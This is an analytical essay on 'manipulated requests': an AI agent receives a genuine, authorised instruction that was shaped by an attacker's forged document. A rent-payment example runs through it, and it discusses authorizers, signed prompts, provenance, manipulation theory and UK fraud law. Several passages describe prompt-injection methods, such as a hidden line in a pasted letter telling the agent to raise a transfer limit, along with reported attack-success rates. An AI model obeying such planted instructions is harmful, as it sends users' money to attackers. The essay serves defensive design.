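# When a validly authorised user request was shaped by a malicious document

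## The problem case and the terms needed to state it

A manipulated request is an instruction that a user gives to an AI agent but would not have given without an attacker's deception. Ordinary security checks establish who sent an instruction and whether that person had permission to send it. A manipulated request passes both checks, so they do not prevent the harm it causes.

In a simple example, an attacker forges a letter from a landlord saying that the landlord has changed banks and wants future payments in a new account, X, which the attacker controls. The tenant believes the letter and asks an agent with access to the tenant's bank account to pay this month's rent. The agent sends the money to X. The tenant did ask for the payment, nobody altered the request on its way to the agent, and tenants may spend their own money as they like. The letter is a tainted document, meaning one whose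 content an attacker wrote or altered, whether it contains commands or only false information.

### Agents, tool calls and authorizers

An agent is an AI model that acts for a user by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a folder of files or a bank's payment system. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, describes the usual loop. The user writes a request in plain language. The model then alternates between reasoning and calling tools, reading what each call returns, until it has a final answer. Each call is a structured command with arguments filled in. Paying the rent might take one call to a tool named something like "send money", with a recipient and an amount as its arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts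 reading as a tool call too, which matters here because opening the landlord's letter is one way the attacker's account number can reach the model.

A tool call that the model writes is only a proposal. A separate component, the authorizer, decides whether it may go ahead. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies authorizers that read the user's request before any tool runs and write down what the agent may do for it. Progent, one such system, produces a list of permitted tools with limits on their arguments and checks every call against the list. Given "pay the rent to account X", such an authorizer would sensibly permit a payment to X and refuse one to anybody else.

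Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorisation concerns what they may do. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authorisation as a right or permission that a system entity has to use a system resource. The tenant's login establishes who they are, and the bank's account rules determine what they may do, but neither establishes whether X belongs to the landlord. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues more generally that a system can determine whether a proposed action stays within set bounds, but can only estimate whether it does what the user wanted, because there is no ground truth to check against before or after the action. The claim about afterwards seems too strong for the rent case, because the tenant will soon say that they meant to pay their landlord, although the money will already have gone.

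### Three ways to ask for the payment

The tenant can word the request in at least three ways, and the attacker's account number enters the system by a different route in each.

In a restated request, the tenant types the detail into the request themselves, as in "pay the rent to account X". Such requests are normal. A set of banking tasks in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), which extends an earlier benchmark called AgentDojo, includes a user who has moved house and gives the agent the new landlord's account, US133000000121212121212, and a rent of 2,200. In *FORK* (2026), a paper on attackers who learn from an agent's refusals, the same account number belongs to the attacker. An agent that received only the tenant's sentence and the number could not tell whether the account was the landlord's or an attacker's.

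Making the request more precise doesn't help either. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave to outside content, and found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the action itself to a document. Their safest category, "fully-specified", covers requests that name the action and every argument. A restated request belongs in that category even though one of its arguments is the attacker's number.

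In a pasted request the tenant copies text from the letter into their own message, perhaps under a line such as "my landlord sent this, can you sort it out?" The number now arrives inside the user's message together with the attacker's wording. Fei and colleagues treat text the user pastes into their own turn as the user's. It is hard to see what else an authorizer could do if all it receives is one message from one authenticated sender, with nothing to mark which part was pasted. But any commands hidden in the letter then carry the user's authority, along with the facts. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *ASPI*, comparing planted instructions that reached the agent in data from a tool with the same instructions placed in the answer to a question the agent had asked its user. For OpenAI's o3 model, attack success rose from 1.8% with the tool data to 34.0%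 with the user's answer. The planted instructions were commands rather than false account numbers, so the result is relevant to pasted letters that contain instructions but doesn't show how agents treat those that contain none.

In a delegating request, the tenant tells the agent to take the detail from the document, as in "make the change the landlord's letter asks for". The message contains no account number, so the agent gets it from the letter. *FORK* gives an example in which the user tells the agent to read a file of landlord notices and adjust the rent accordingly. The genuine notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change the scheduled payment from 1,100 to 1,200 and keep the same recipient. The attacker appends a second notice, supposedly from the property management, with a different account and a rent of 1,450.

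Users delegate to different degrees. Ma and colleagues distinguish a user who names the action and leaves an argument to the file ("pay the bill in" a given file) from one who also leaves the choice of action to it ("do everything on my to-do list"). *FORK*'s user also differs from the deceived tenant. *FORK*'s user had a genuine notice to act on and would have sent the same request without the attacker, so the decision to ask was sound even though the attacker had corrupted the file. A tenant who says "make the change it asks for" because of the forged letter has sent a manipulated request in the full sense.

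### Signatures, tags and provenance

Cryptographic authorisation is permission proved by a signature or similar tag that an attacker cannot forge without the key. A signer makes a digital signature by running a calculation on the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists three things a signature provides: evidence of where the message came from, evidence that nobody has changed it, and non-repudiation, which means the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed with a secret key that the sender and checker share. According to NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry, a MAC provides authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, since either holder of the shared key could have made the tag.

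Designers have applied both tools to agents. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt together with an identifier, a link to the prompt it came from, and a policy. Fei and colleagues attach a MAC tag to each of the user's messages when it arrives. Either scheme would detect a change to the account number made after signing or tagging, because the signature or tag would no longer match. Whoever forged the letter has no reason to make such a change, because X was already in the message when the tenant sent it.

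Provenance is a record of who or what produced a piece of text or a value, and how it reached the agent. The World Wide Web Consortium's data model, *PROV-DM*, describes it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge how far to trust it. Surapani and colleagues keep provenance separate from authority. One graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a second records where content came from and where it can flow. An authorizer should consult both graphs when the agent proposes a call.

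How much the second graph helps depends on the form of the request. If the tenant delegated, the graph shows that X came from a letter, and a cautious authorizer can treat such a payee with suspicion. If the tenant restated the number, the graph correctly shows that X came from the tenant, but it leaves out the attacker because the tenant read and believed the letter outside the system, before the record began.

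### Prompt injection, and who is deceived

Prompt injection is a better-known attack that is easy to confuse with this one. In the direct form, the person typing to the model supplies text that overrides the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read while it works, and that text steers the agent without the user suspecting anything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because many applications put the developer's instructions and outside data into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them.

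Their survey also indicates what injected text usually looks like. They confirmed about 15,400 cases, most of them from a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata, and 99% were attempts to override the model's task outright. These texts are written for machines, whereas a forged rent letter works only if a person sees it and finds it ordinary. The letter needs no commands, so a filter that looks for text resembling instructions may not flag it.

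The order of events also differs. *Are You Sure?* (2026) contrasts phishing, in which the human is the direct and final target, with what it calls agent-mediated deception, in which the attacker first corrupts the agent's data, tools or memory and the agent then misleads its trusting user. In the restated rent request, the letter first deceives the tenant, as in phishing, and the agent then does what the tenant asked. Making the agent more obedient to its user or immune to injection would not help, because an agent with both qualities would still send the money to X.

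Something similar holds for the delegating form, at least on one view. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents a defence that compares what an agent did with what the user's request allowed. It excludes requests like "do what the email says" from the defence's scope, on the grounds that the agent is following the user's plan with data from a source the user chose to trust, which somebody has corrupted, and is not confused about its permissions. This description of the agent's conduct seems right, though it is disputable whether it should excuse the defence from covering such requests.

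In one test by Fei and colleagues, the user gives the landlord's real account, an attacker's notice states a different one as plain data, and the user then asks to pay the rent. An authorizer that worked only from the user's own words never accepted the account in the notice. They conclude that a notice cannot redirect the payment unless the user requests a change of account, which is what the forged letter in the rent example gets the tenant to do.

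### The conditions of the case

Five conditions together define the case:

1. The request comes from the genuine user.
2. The message reaches the agent intact.
3. The action lies within the user's rights.
4. An attacker has influenced the beliefs that led the user to make the request.
5. The user would reject the result if they knew the facts.

Software can test the first three against a key, a tag and a table of permissions. The other two concern what the tenant believed and what the tenant would have wanted, and "influenced" and "knew the facts" need more precise definitions before anyone could test them. Designers of authorisation systems know about this gap. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for proving who may approve a transaction, lists the risks it does not remove. One is that someone may deceive a properly authorised person about an invoice's purpose, beneficiary or legitimacy.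 Another is that nobody may be able to reverse a payment after a valid approval was obtained by fraud.

If the request did not come from the genuine user, the problem is impersonation or misattribution. An attacker might steal a credential from an agent or tool and replay it elsewhere, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) classes as token theft. Or the system might misattribute a request by crediting the tenant with text that someone or something else wrote. Both are failures to identify the source of a request, so better authentication is at least the right kind of remedy.

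Suppose instead that the tenant enters the landlord's true account and an attacker replaces it with X in transit. This is tampering, which signatures and MACs are designed to detect.

If the action falls outside the user's rights, the case is one of overreach. For example, the deceived tenant might ask the agent to pay from a flatmate's account. The authorizer does not need to detect the deception to refuse, because the tenant is not allowed to spend the flatmate's money, whatever the reason for asking.

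The fourth condition can fail in several ways. If there is no attacker, the tenant may have mistyped a digit, which is an honest mistake. If an attacker manipulates the agent without changing the tenant's beliefs, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. *Delegation Without Trust* classifies this under an older term, the confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that an outsider induces to misuse it: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." If an attacker threatens the tenant without deceiving them, the attack is coercion, which *Provable Authority* lists separately from deception.

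The last variation drops the requirement that the user would reject the result. In it, the landlord really has switched to account X, but an impatient letting agent forged the landlord's signature to announce the change sooner. The tenant has acted on a forged document, but the rent has gone where the tenant wanted. An authorizer that blocked the payment because of the forgery would have stopped the tenant from paying the landlord.

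## When a genuine request counts as manipulated

### Order, purpose and wider aim

A tenant who tells an agent to pay the rent to account X intends at least three things. The literal order is to send the money to X, the purpose is to pay the landlord, and the wider aim is to keep the flat. The tenant cares about X only because they believe it is the landlord's account, and about paying the landlord mostly because they want to keep the flat.

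Carrying out an order usually achieves its purpose, so nobody needs to tell the two apart. The forged letter separates them by changing one belief. The tenant still wants to pay the landlord and keep the flat, but now orders a payment to X because they believe the money will reach the landlord. An agent then cannot both follow the order and serve its purpose.

A fraudster can also deceive someone about what a payment is for, for example by asking for a deposit on a flat that does not exist. The money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but it buys nothing. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 18* (2023), which defines the scams that UK payment firms must report, covers both this kind of deception and deception about who will receive the money. In both cases, the regulator treats the customer as having authorised the payment, even though they did so because they were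 deceived.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, though most distinguish it from coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups.

One group holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine, but hardly anything else meets that standard. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore propose a milder one, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would still call nagging manipulative. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would include too much, such as dressing well for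 a job interview.

The rent letter doesn't fit this group well either. The tenant reasons well: rent goes to the landlord, the landlord has moved to account X, so the rent goes to X. The attack would fail on someone who could not draw that conclusion. Renzo's version fits better, because he holds that a manipulator uses a person's ability to act on reasons to make them respond badly to the reasons they have.

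A second group treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason that looks like a good one. Iago does all three to Othello, while the forger gives the tenant a false belief. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails in the cases that matter most. The account has difficulty explaining emotional blackmail, because a friend who openly threatens to sulk may be telling the truth about what will happen.

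The remaining idea is that manipulation is a kind of pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe an unconvinced patient who takes a drug to keep the peace, because the doctor has made it clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses. This pressure is stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. But a polite notice of new bank details can cheat a tenant out of the rent without a deadline, a threat or any other pressure. Most of the writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

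Some philosophers have tried to combine the accounts. Rudinow defines manipulation as either deceiving someone or playing on their supposed weakness. Noggle (2025) argues that trickery and pressure both involve mistakes, because trickery produces faulty beliefs or feelings, while pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement. Cohen (2025) thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work, and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees.

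The dispute matters less for the rent case than it may seem to. Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often do without an agreed definition if it identifies the feature people object to. In the rent case that feature is plainly deception, and the definition of a manipulated request is already based on it. That definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "manipulated". If a friend nags the tenant into lending them 500 and the tenant asks the agent to send it, the friend may have behaved badly, but the request is not manipulated in this sense because the tenant knows where the money is going and why.

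### Error, persuasion, advertising and second thoughts

An honest error can leave the tenant in the same position as a forgery. If the real landlord changes banks and mistypes a digit of the new account number in the letter, the tenant has a false belief about the account, sends the rent to a stranger and would not have done so if they had known. The request is mistaken but not manipulated, because nobody set out to deceive the tenant.

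Rational persuasion changes what people ask for by giving them reasons the persuader thinks are good. The landlord may well want the rent paid into a new account for selfish reasons, such as a better interest rate. A truthful letter announcing the change is still persuasion, because having a stake in the outcome does not make an influence deceptive.

It is harder to say when advertising manipulates. The economist Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire", while Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics mostly object to advertisements that work by association instead of information, such as those that linked cigarettes with a vigorous cowboy. On the definition used here, "subscribe me to it" is not a manipulated request just because an advertisement made a budgeting app look glamorous, however little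 it appealed to reason. The request might be manipulated if the advertisement hid a charge.

A change of mind doesn't make a request manipulated, because it involves no false belief. The tenant might pay the landlord and then wish they had spent the money on a holiday. They would now reject the result because they want something different, but no fact available at the time would have stopped them. Facts that arise later, such as the landlord's bank collapsing a week after the payment, don't make the request manipulated either.

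### Fraud about the act and fraud about the reasons

Lawyers have long distinguished two ways of obtaining a signature by fraud. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts* separates them by what the victim thinks they are doing. Fraud may lead someone to agree to an act they would otherwise have refused, which American lawyers call fraud in the inducement, or to misunderstand what the act is, which they call fraud in the factum.

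CALI's *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, a law teaching text, illustrates fraud in the factum with holiday cards. Each year Teresa prepares cards for Edith to sign. One year she slips in an agreement, disguised as a card, in which Edith promises to pay a car dealer $10,000 for a car for Teresa. Edith signs it with the rest. She never agreed to buy a car, and an agreement obtained this way is void, meaning it never had any legal effect.

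If Teresa had instead persuaded Edith to buy the car by lying about its condition, Edith would have known that she was signing a contract for a car. That contract is voidable, which means it takes effect but Edith may have it set aside. The difference matters when an innocent third person is involved. A North Carolina judgment in the Caselaw Access Project's collection, about promissory notes the plaintiff had bought, explains that fraud in the inducement makes a note voidable between the original parties but leaves it binding when an innocent outsider holds it. A bank that carries out a deceived customer's order is usually an innocent outsider too.

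The restated request is a case of fraud in the inducement. The tenant who types "pay the rent to account X" knows that they are ordering a payment, how much it is and which account it will go to, and is wrong only about who owns the account.

A pasted request can contain both kinds of fraud. The tenant has seen the new account number and wants the agent to use it, so the fraud about the number concerns the tenant's reasons. But suppose the pasted text also contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to raise the tenant's transfer limit, and the tenant doesn't know it is there. That line resembles the agreement among Edith's cards, because the tenant thinks they are passing on a notice about rent but is also giving an order about limits. The comparison is open to challenge because Williston requires a *reasonable* belief that one is signing something else, and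 a court might think it careless to paste unread text into a message to an agent that can move money.

Delegating requests fall between the two. A tenant who writes "make the change the landlord's letter asks for" after reading a forged letter understands the change but is mistaken about who wants it, which is again fraud in the inducement. A tenant who has not read the letter knowingly leaves the content open, much like someone who signs a form with a blank in it. They understand the kind of act they are requesting but have no particular account in mind. Who should answer for the detail that fills the blank is a separate problem.

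### Philipp v Barclays

The leading English case on deceived customers is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In 2018 a fraudster telephoned Dr Philipp, claimed to work for the financial regulator alongside the National Crime Agency, and persuaded him and his wife that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". Mrs Philipp went to her branch twice and ordered payments of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before making each payment, and she confirmed both. A police officer had already visited the couple to warn them, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate. The bank froze the account after the police contacted it. This stopped a third payment of £250,000, which the Philipps tried to push through by inventing an urgent contract. They lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

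Mrs Philipp argued that the bank should not have carried out her orders if it had reasonable grounds for believing that someone was defrauding her. The High Court dismissed the claim without a trial, and the Court of Appeal revived it. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the bank on this point. Lord Leggatt wrote that a bank's duty to carry out a customer's valid order is strict, and that its separate duty to take reasonable care applies only where the order is unclear, leaves the bank some choice about how to carry it out, or may not be valid.

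Mrs Philipp relied on the earlier *Quincecare* cases, in which courts had held that banks must sometimes question a payment order before carrying it out. In those cases, someone acting for the customer, such as a company's chairman, had ordered payments in order to steal the customer's money. Lord Leggatt explained that customers don't authorise their representatives to steal from them, so a bank with grounds for suspicion must check whether the order is really the customer's. Mrs Philipp owned the account and had given the order herself, so there was nothing for the bank to check.

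Her lawyers also argued that she had not "really intended" to pay criminals. The court answered that a desire based on a mistaken belief is still a real desire, even when someone's lie caused the mistake. Lord Leggatt quoted an earlier judge's remark that "Fraud does not negative intention." In the terms used above, Mrs Philipp intended the order, and the fraud defeated only her purpose. She had a claim against the fraudster, but her order to the bank was still valid. The court's answer applies almost word for word to the restated rent request.

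The judgment leaves open one different approach. In 1978 an Australian judge suggested that a bank should not follow an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customers "would not desire their orders to be carried out" had they known what the bank knew. The Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected this test, but it noted that the test applies only when the bank knows something the customer doesn't. A tip from the police might meet that condition, but the size and destination of Mrs Philipp's payments could not, because she knew both. An agent that has only the tenant's message and account number X is in the same position as the bank before the police called.

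A power to refuse a payment also does not create a duty to refuse it. Barclays' terms allowed it to decline payments that it reasonably connected with fraud, and this covered the third transfer. Without such a term, Mrs Philipp could in principle have sued the bank if its refusal had cost her money. The court allowed one claim to continue, that the bank had been too slow to try to recover the payments after she reported the fraud. *APP Fraud After Philipp v Barclays* (Oakes, 2024) describes three later cases in which courts considered a freestanding "retrieval duty" and claims for restitution.

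Booysen (2024), in *The Bank's Duty of Care as Payment Agent*, criticises the decision. She notes that earlier judges had described the duty more broadly, as guarding customers against fraud, even though their cases involved dishonest representatives. The Supreme Court also allowed that reliable information about a fraud might justify holding back a payment, and if so, she sees no great obstacle to recognising a duty of care. She prefers Singapore's approach. In *Hsu Ann Mei*, a bank refused to close an elderly customer's account because staff suspected that the instruction expressed the wishes of her forceful daughter. The Court of Appeal asked whether the bank had reason to doubt that the order represented the customer's "true wishes", and found for the bank.

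Booysen reads *Hsu Ann Mei* as showing that a bank should decline orders when it has concerns about a third party's influence, and argues that scammers who groom their victims exert much the same influence as the daughter did. This is plausible, but the case supports it less than it seems to. The bank had refused and the customer sued it for refusing, so the court decided only that the bank was entitled to refuse, not that a bank must compensate a customer when it pays. The staff could also see the daughter pressuring the customer, whereas they would not see a customer being misled by a forged letter.

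### Who bears the loss now

Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the Payment Systems Regulator to make payment firms refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim instructs their own bank to send money to the fraudster. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. According to the regulator's *APP scams PSP information sheet*, the scheme protects individuals, charities and very small businesses that have sent money to a UK account since 7 October 2024, and they must claim within 13 months of the last payment. The information sheet covers Faster Payments, the system behind most ordinary UK transfers, and the regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* confirms that the rules also apply to CHAPS, a system for large transfers.

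A payment like the tenant's would normally qualify if X were a UK account, but the Philipps' payments would not qualify even today because the money went abroad. Booysen's other complaint also still applies, since larger businesses are protected by neither the scheme nor a common-law duty.

A payment firm can reject a scam victim's refund claim only if it proves gross negligence, and it cannot use that ground against a vulnerable customer. The law firm Allen & Overy explains that customers must consider specific warnings from their bank or the police that clearly assess how likely the payment is to be a scam, and must report a suspected fraud promptly.

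The Payment Systems Regulator published an independent evaluation in July 2026. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that firms now refund 97% of claims within the scheme's scope, with no evidence of the reckless behaviour some had predicted from customers who expected a refund. Treatment still varies between banks. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The consultation is to include guidance on how much caution firms may expect of customers.

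The customer's order is still valid. Separate regulations already require banks to refund payments that the customer never authorised, usually by the end of the next business day. The new scheme exists because deceived customers do authorise their payments, and it moves the loss to the payment firms while still treating those payments as authorised.

### Hard cases for the definition

The definition compares the request with what the user would have done without the deception but knowing nothing more than before. A similar-sounding test is whether the user would have made the request if they had known the truth. Both tests give the same result in the plain rent case, because the tenant would have paid the landlord's old account whether they had never seen the letter or knew it was forged.

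Now suppose every sentence in the letter is true. A letting agency collected the rent through account X until the landlord dismissed it last month. The agency writes to the tenant that everyone in the building paid their rent into X last year. The tenant concludes that X is the right account and asks the agent to pay. They would not have asked if they had known of the dismissal, so the informed test correctly counts the request as manipulated. Used alone, though, the test would count far too many requests as manipulated, since almost any seller leaves out some fact that would have put off some buyer. The agency's intention has to decide. If it chose true facts to create a false belief, it deceived the tenant and the request is manipulated. If it wrote the letter before the landlord dismissed it, the tenant merely has old information and the request is not manipulated.

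A request can still be manipulated if the user suspects a forgery but goes ahead. Say the rent is 1,100 and the tenant puts the chance of forgery at 20%. Paying X then carries an expected loss of 220. Not paying carries an 80% chance of missing a genuine payment. If that would cost the tenant more than 275 in fees and trouble, the expected loss from not paying is above 220, so paying looks better, although telephoning the landlord would be better than either. The forger only had to keep the tenant's doubt small enough for paying to seem worthwhile. Whether the tenant was grossly negligent is a separate question, which affects the refund. Someone who is certain that the letter is forged and pays anyway, perhaps as the forger's accomplice, has no relevant false belief and has sent an ordinary request.

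A forged document does not always make the resulting request manipulated. A patient attacker might begin with a harmless forgery, such as a friendly reminder to pay the rent into the landlord's usual account, so that the next letter looks familiar. The tenant was going to pay that account anyway, so the request is not manipulated. A backup plan complicates the definition. Suppose that if the letter about X had failed, the attacker's partner would have telephoned, posing as the landlord, and talked the tenant into paying X. The tenant would then have paid X even without the letter, although the letter is what deceived them. The definition still covers this case if "an attacker's deception" means the whole scheme, including the planned call. The informed test covers it without that clarification, because a tenant who knew who owned X would have refused both the letter and the caller.

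The two tests produce opposite results when a forged document is correct. In the earlier example, an impatient letting agent forges the landlord's signature on a notice of a real change of account. Without the forgery, the tenant would have paid the old account this month, so the request is manipulated under the one-line definition. But a fully informed tenant would still have asked to pay X, because the landlord wants the money there. A request therefore counts as manipulated only if it also leads to a result the user would reject.

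Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which the forger believes that account X belongs to an accomplice but it is the landlord's. Noggle's 1996 account and Mills's depend on what the manipulator takes to be faulty, so this would be manipulation. Under Hanna's account it would not be, because the belief must be objectively faulty and the tenant's belief about the account is true. Hanna's standard is more useful to an agent deciding whether to pay, since the rent arrives where the tenant wants it, though anyone investigating the forger would have good reason to prefer a standard based on the manipulator's view.

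"Informed" also has to mean informed of everything relevant to the purpose. If the tenant knew only that the signature was false, they would probably stop the payment and call the landlord, but they would let it go through if they also knew that the account was genuine. An agent that detects the forgery knows only that the signature is false, so it would be right to pause and ask even if the request turns out not to be manipulated.

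## What a valid signature on a request proves

If the tenant read the landlord's letter on paper, the agent can't examine the forged signature, only the one on the tenant's own request. *Protecting Context and Prompts*, by Mohan Rajagopalan and Vinay Rao, describes one of the strictest schemes for checking signatures on requests, and the restated rent request passes every step.

### The rent request as an authenticated prompt

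The scheme turns every instruction into a record, which Rajagopalan and Rao call an authenticated prompt:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

Here "parent" is a link to the prompt that this one came from, and σ is the signature. To make the signature, the software computes a hash of the other fields (a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes) and signs it with a private key.

When the tenant types "pay the rent to account X", the software creates a root prompt, meaning one with no parent. It builds the policy from the tenant's credentials and role, the organisation's rules and any restrictions the tenant has added. Suppose this policy permits payments of up to 1,500 and denies changes to account settings. The agent signs the record with its own key, even for a root prompt, so the signature shows that this agent recorded the sentence. The login that opened the session is the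 evidence that the sentence came from the tenant.

The agent then derives a second prompt, perhaps "send 1,100 to account X". This prompt includes its parent's text, identifier and signature, so that a checker can trace the chain backwards. It also includes the root prompt's text, identifier and signature, so the user's original wording stays with every later action, however long the chain grows. Here the parent is also the root, and the preserved wording includes the attacker's account number.

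Each policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints, such as a spending limit. A derived prompt gets the intersection of its parent's policy, the tool's policy and the organisation's policy. It may use only what all three allow and none denies, and the tightest constraint applies. If the payment tool has a limit of 5,000 and the organisation has a limit of 2,000, the tenant's limit of 1,500 still applies.

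The main theorem follows almost at once. Let π(P) be the set of operations that prompt P permits. For any chain of prompts P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ,

π(Pⱼ) ⊆ π(Pᵢ) whenever i < j.

Permissions can't grow along the chain, because intersecting two sets never adds members. Two further theorems state that anything the root prompt denies stays denied for all its descendants, so an agent can't reach a forbidden file by combining several harmless calls. Another limits the length of a chain. None of this blocks the rent payment, because the tenant had permission to pay 1,100 to X at the start and still does.

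A checkpoint in front of the payment tool now looks up the caller's public key, verifies the signature, recomputes the combined policy and checks the request against the denied and allowed lists. It also rejects any request with an out-of-date sequence number, so an attacker can't replay an old one. The rent request passes, and the tool sends 1,100 to X and signs the result.

Rajagopalan and Rao protect the agent's working record in a similar way. After each action the software computes a new fingerprint from the old one:

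H₁ = SHA256(H₀ ‖ σ ‖ result)

SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means the items are joined end to end. Anyone who later inserts, deletes or alters an entry breaks the chain. The rent payment leaves the chain intact, and an auditor who checks the chain will find an accurate history of the payment with no trace of the letter.

In the optional last layer, a language model compares the root prompt with the proposed operation and scores how far the meaning has drifted, from 0 to 1. "Pay the rent to account X" and "send 1,100 to account X" have nearly the same meaning.

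If the user pastes the letter into the request, including the hidden line about raising the transfer limit, that line becomes part of the root text, so the drift check compares the agent's actions with wording that the attacker partly wrote. The policy in this example would still refuse to raise the limit, because it denies changes to account settings, but it would allow the payment to X.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system that locks the user's exact prompt before the agent reads any outside source, so the agent cannot modify it afterwards. The paper lists "intent substitution" among the attacks that this step mitigates. Locking the prompt first helps against attacks on the agent, but the forged letter had already influenced the user's request before the session began.

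### What the tests covered

Rajagopalan and Rao evaluated their scheme against six categories of attack, which they describe as exhaustive:

- Injection plants commands in documents or other outside content.
- Obfuscation disguises a forbidden request, for example by splitting the word "credentials" into pieces.
- Semantic drift rephrases the request, so that "credentials" becomes "auth files".
- Context poisoning inserts false entries into the agent's history, such as a claim that the user is an administrator.
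- Tool chaining combines permitted calls to reach a forbidden result.
- Replay reuses an old signed prompt in a new session.

The paper reports 100% detection, no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. It gives one representative attack for each category and promises full details in appendices upon acceptance, but it doesn't state how many attacks or legitimate requests the percentages are based on. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a companion paper on controlling tool calls, reports the same detection and false-positive rates over 174 test cases.

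None of the six categories covers a deceived user, although the threat model gives the attacker complete control over documents. The attacks considered all interfere with the agent, its records or its messages. Under this evaluation, the rent request is legitimate and blocking it would be a false positive.

The paper acknowledges part of this limit, stating that its primitives "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". It also lists "intent preservation" among the system's objectives. The two statements are compatible because, in the companion paper, Rajagopalan and Rao define enforcing intent as making sure that operations satisfy organisational policies, which users must supply. A payment to X satisfies the policy, so in this sense it preserves the tenant's intent. Engineers can work with this definition, but a reader could easily assume that "intent preservation"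 guarantees more than this.

### From "the key says" to "the tenant says"

An older piece of theory makes it possible to state exactly what follows from a valid signature. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, devised a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request. It deals with principals, which include people, machines and cryptographic keys, and with the statements they make. "A says s" means roughly that A has made statement s. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that whatever A says counts as said by B:

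(A ⇒ B) ⊃ ((A says s) ⊃ (B says s))

The symbol ⊃ means "implies". Let s be the statement that 1,100 should go from the tenant's account to X, let T be the tenant and suppose that the tenant signs with a key K of their own. The bank's computer can then reason as follows:

1. K says s, because the signature is valid.
2. K ⇒ T, because the bank has registered the key as the tenant's.
3. T says s, from lines 1 and 2.
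4. T controls s, because the bank's access list trusts the tenant about this account.
5. Therefore s, and the bank pays.

"T controls s" is short for (T says s) ⊃ s. When s is a command, this means that the computer will obey T. With authenticated prompts, the key belongs to the agent, so a valid signature establishes only "the agent says that the tenant says s", which the logic calls quoting. To treat the agent as acting for the tenant, the computer also needs evidence that the tenant delegated authority to the agent.

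The derivation does not prove "T wants the effect of s". The language has no operator for wanting, and adding one would not be enough. Suppose all five lines are true for two tenants. The first tenant's landlord owns X, and that tenant wants what will happen. For the second tenant, a thief owns X, and the tenant does not want what will happen. The conclusion is true for only one of them, so it cannot follow from the five lines. Adding an axiom that people want the effects of whatever they say would not help, because the second tenant is a counterexample to it.

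Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) explain in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* that "A says s" means only that the system may proceed as though A had uttered s, even though A "may never have seen s". They also point out that keystrokes, wires and keys always come between a person and a program, so a computer has to infer who was responsible from what arrived on a channel.

The logic can represent the tenant's mistake. Let r be the statement that X is the landlord's account. The forger's letter, in which the landlord appears to assert r, amounts to "the forger says that the landlord says r". Lampson and colleagues warn that such a quotation doesn't mean the quoted party said anything, because the quoter could be mistaken or lying. A computer following their rules would not conclude "the landlord says r" from the quotation without evidence that the writer of the letter speaks for the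 landlord. The tenant drew that conclusion while reading the letter, and then sent the bank s without r.

Letting the bank trust the tenant about r as well would not help. The computer could then validly deduce, from the tenant's word alone, the false conclusion that X belongs to the landlord. The useful premises would be that the bank trusts the landlord about r and that the landlord has said r.

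### What a signer can deny

Agent systems differ in how far they provide non-repudiation. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each user message with a MAC, a tag made with a shared key, so its record would convince the operator but might not convince a court. A signature made with a private key that only the user holds could convince both.

Surapani and colleagues call this stronger guarantee key-holder non-repudiation and say designers can achieve it reliably. They distinguish it from intent non-repudiation, which would prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. They regard intent non-repudiation as an open problem because an agent's reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record, comes between the task a person approves and the resulting tool call.

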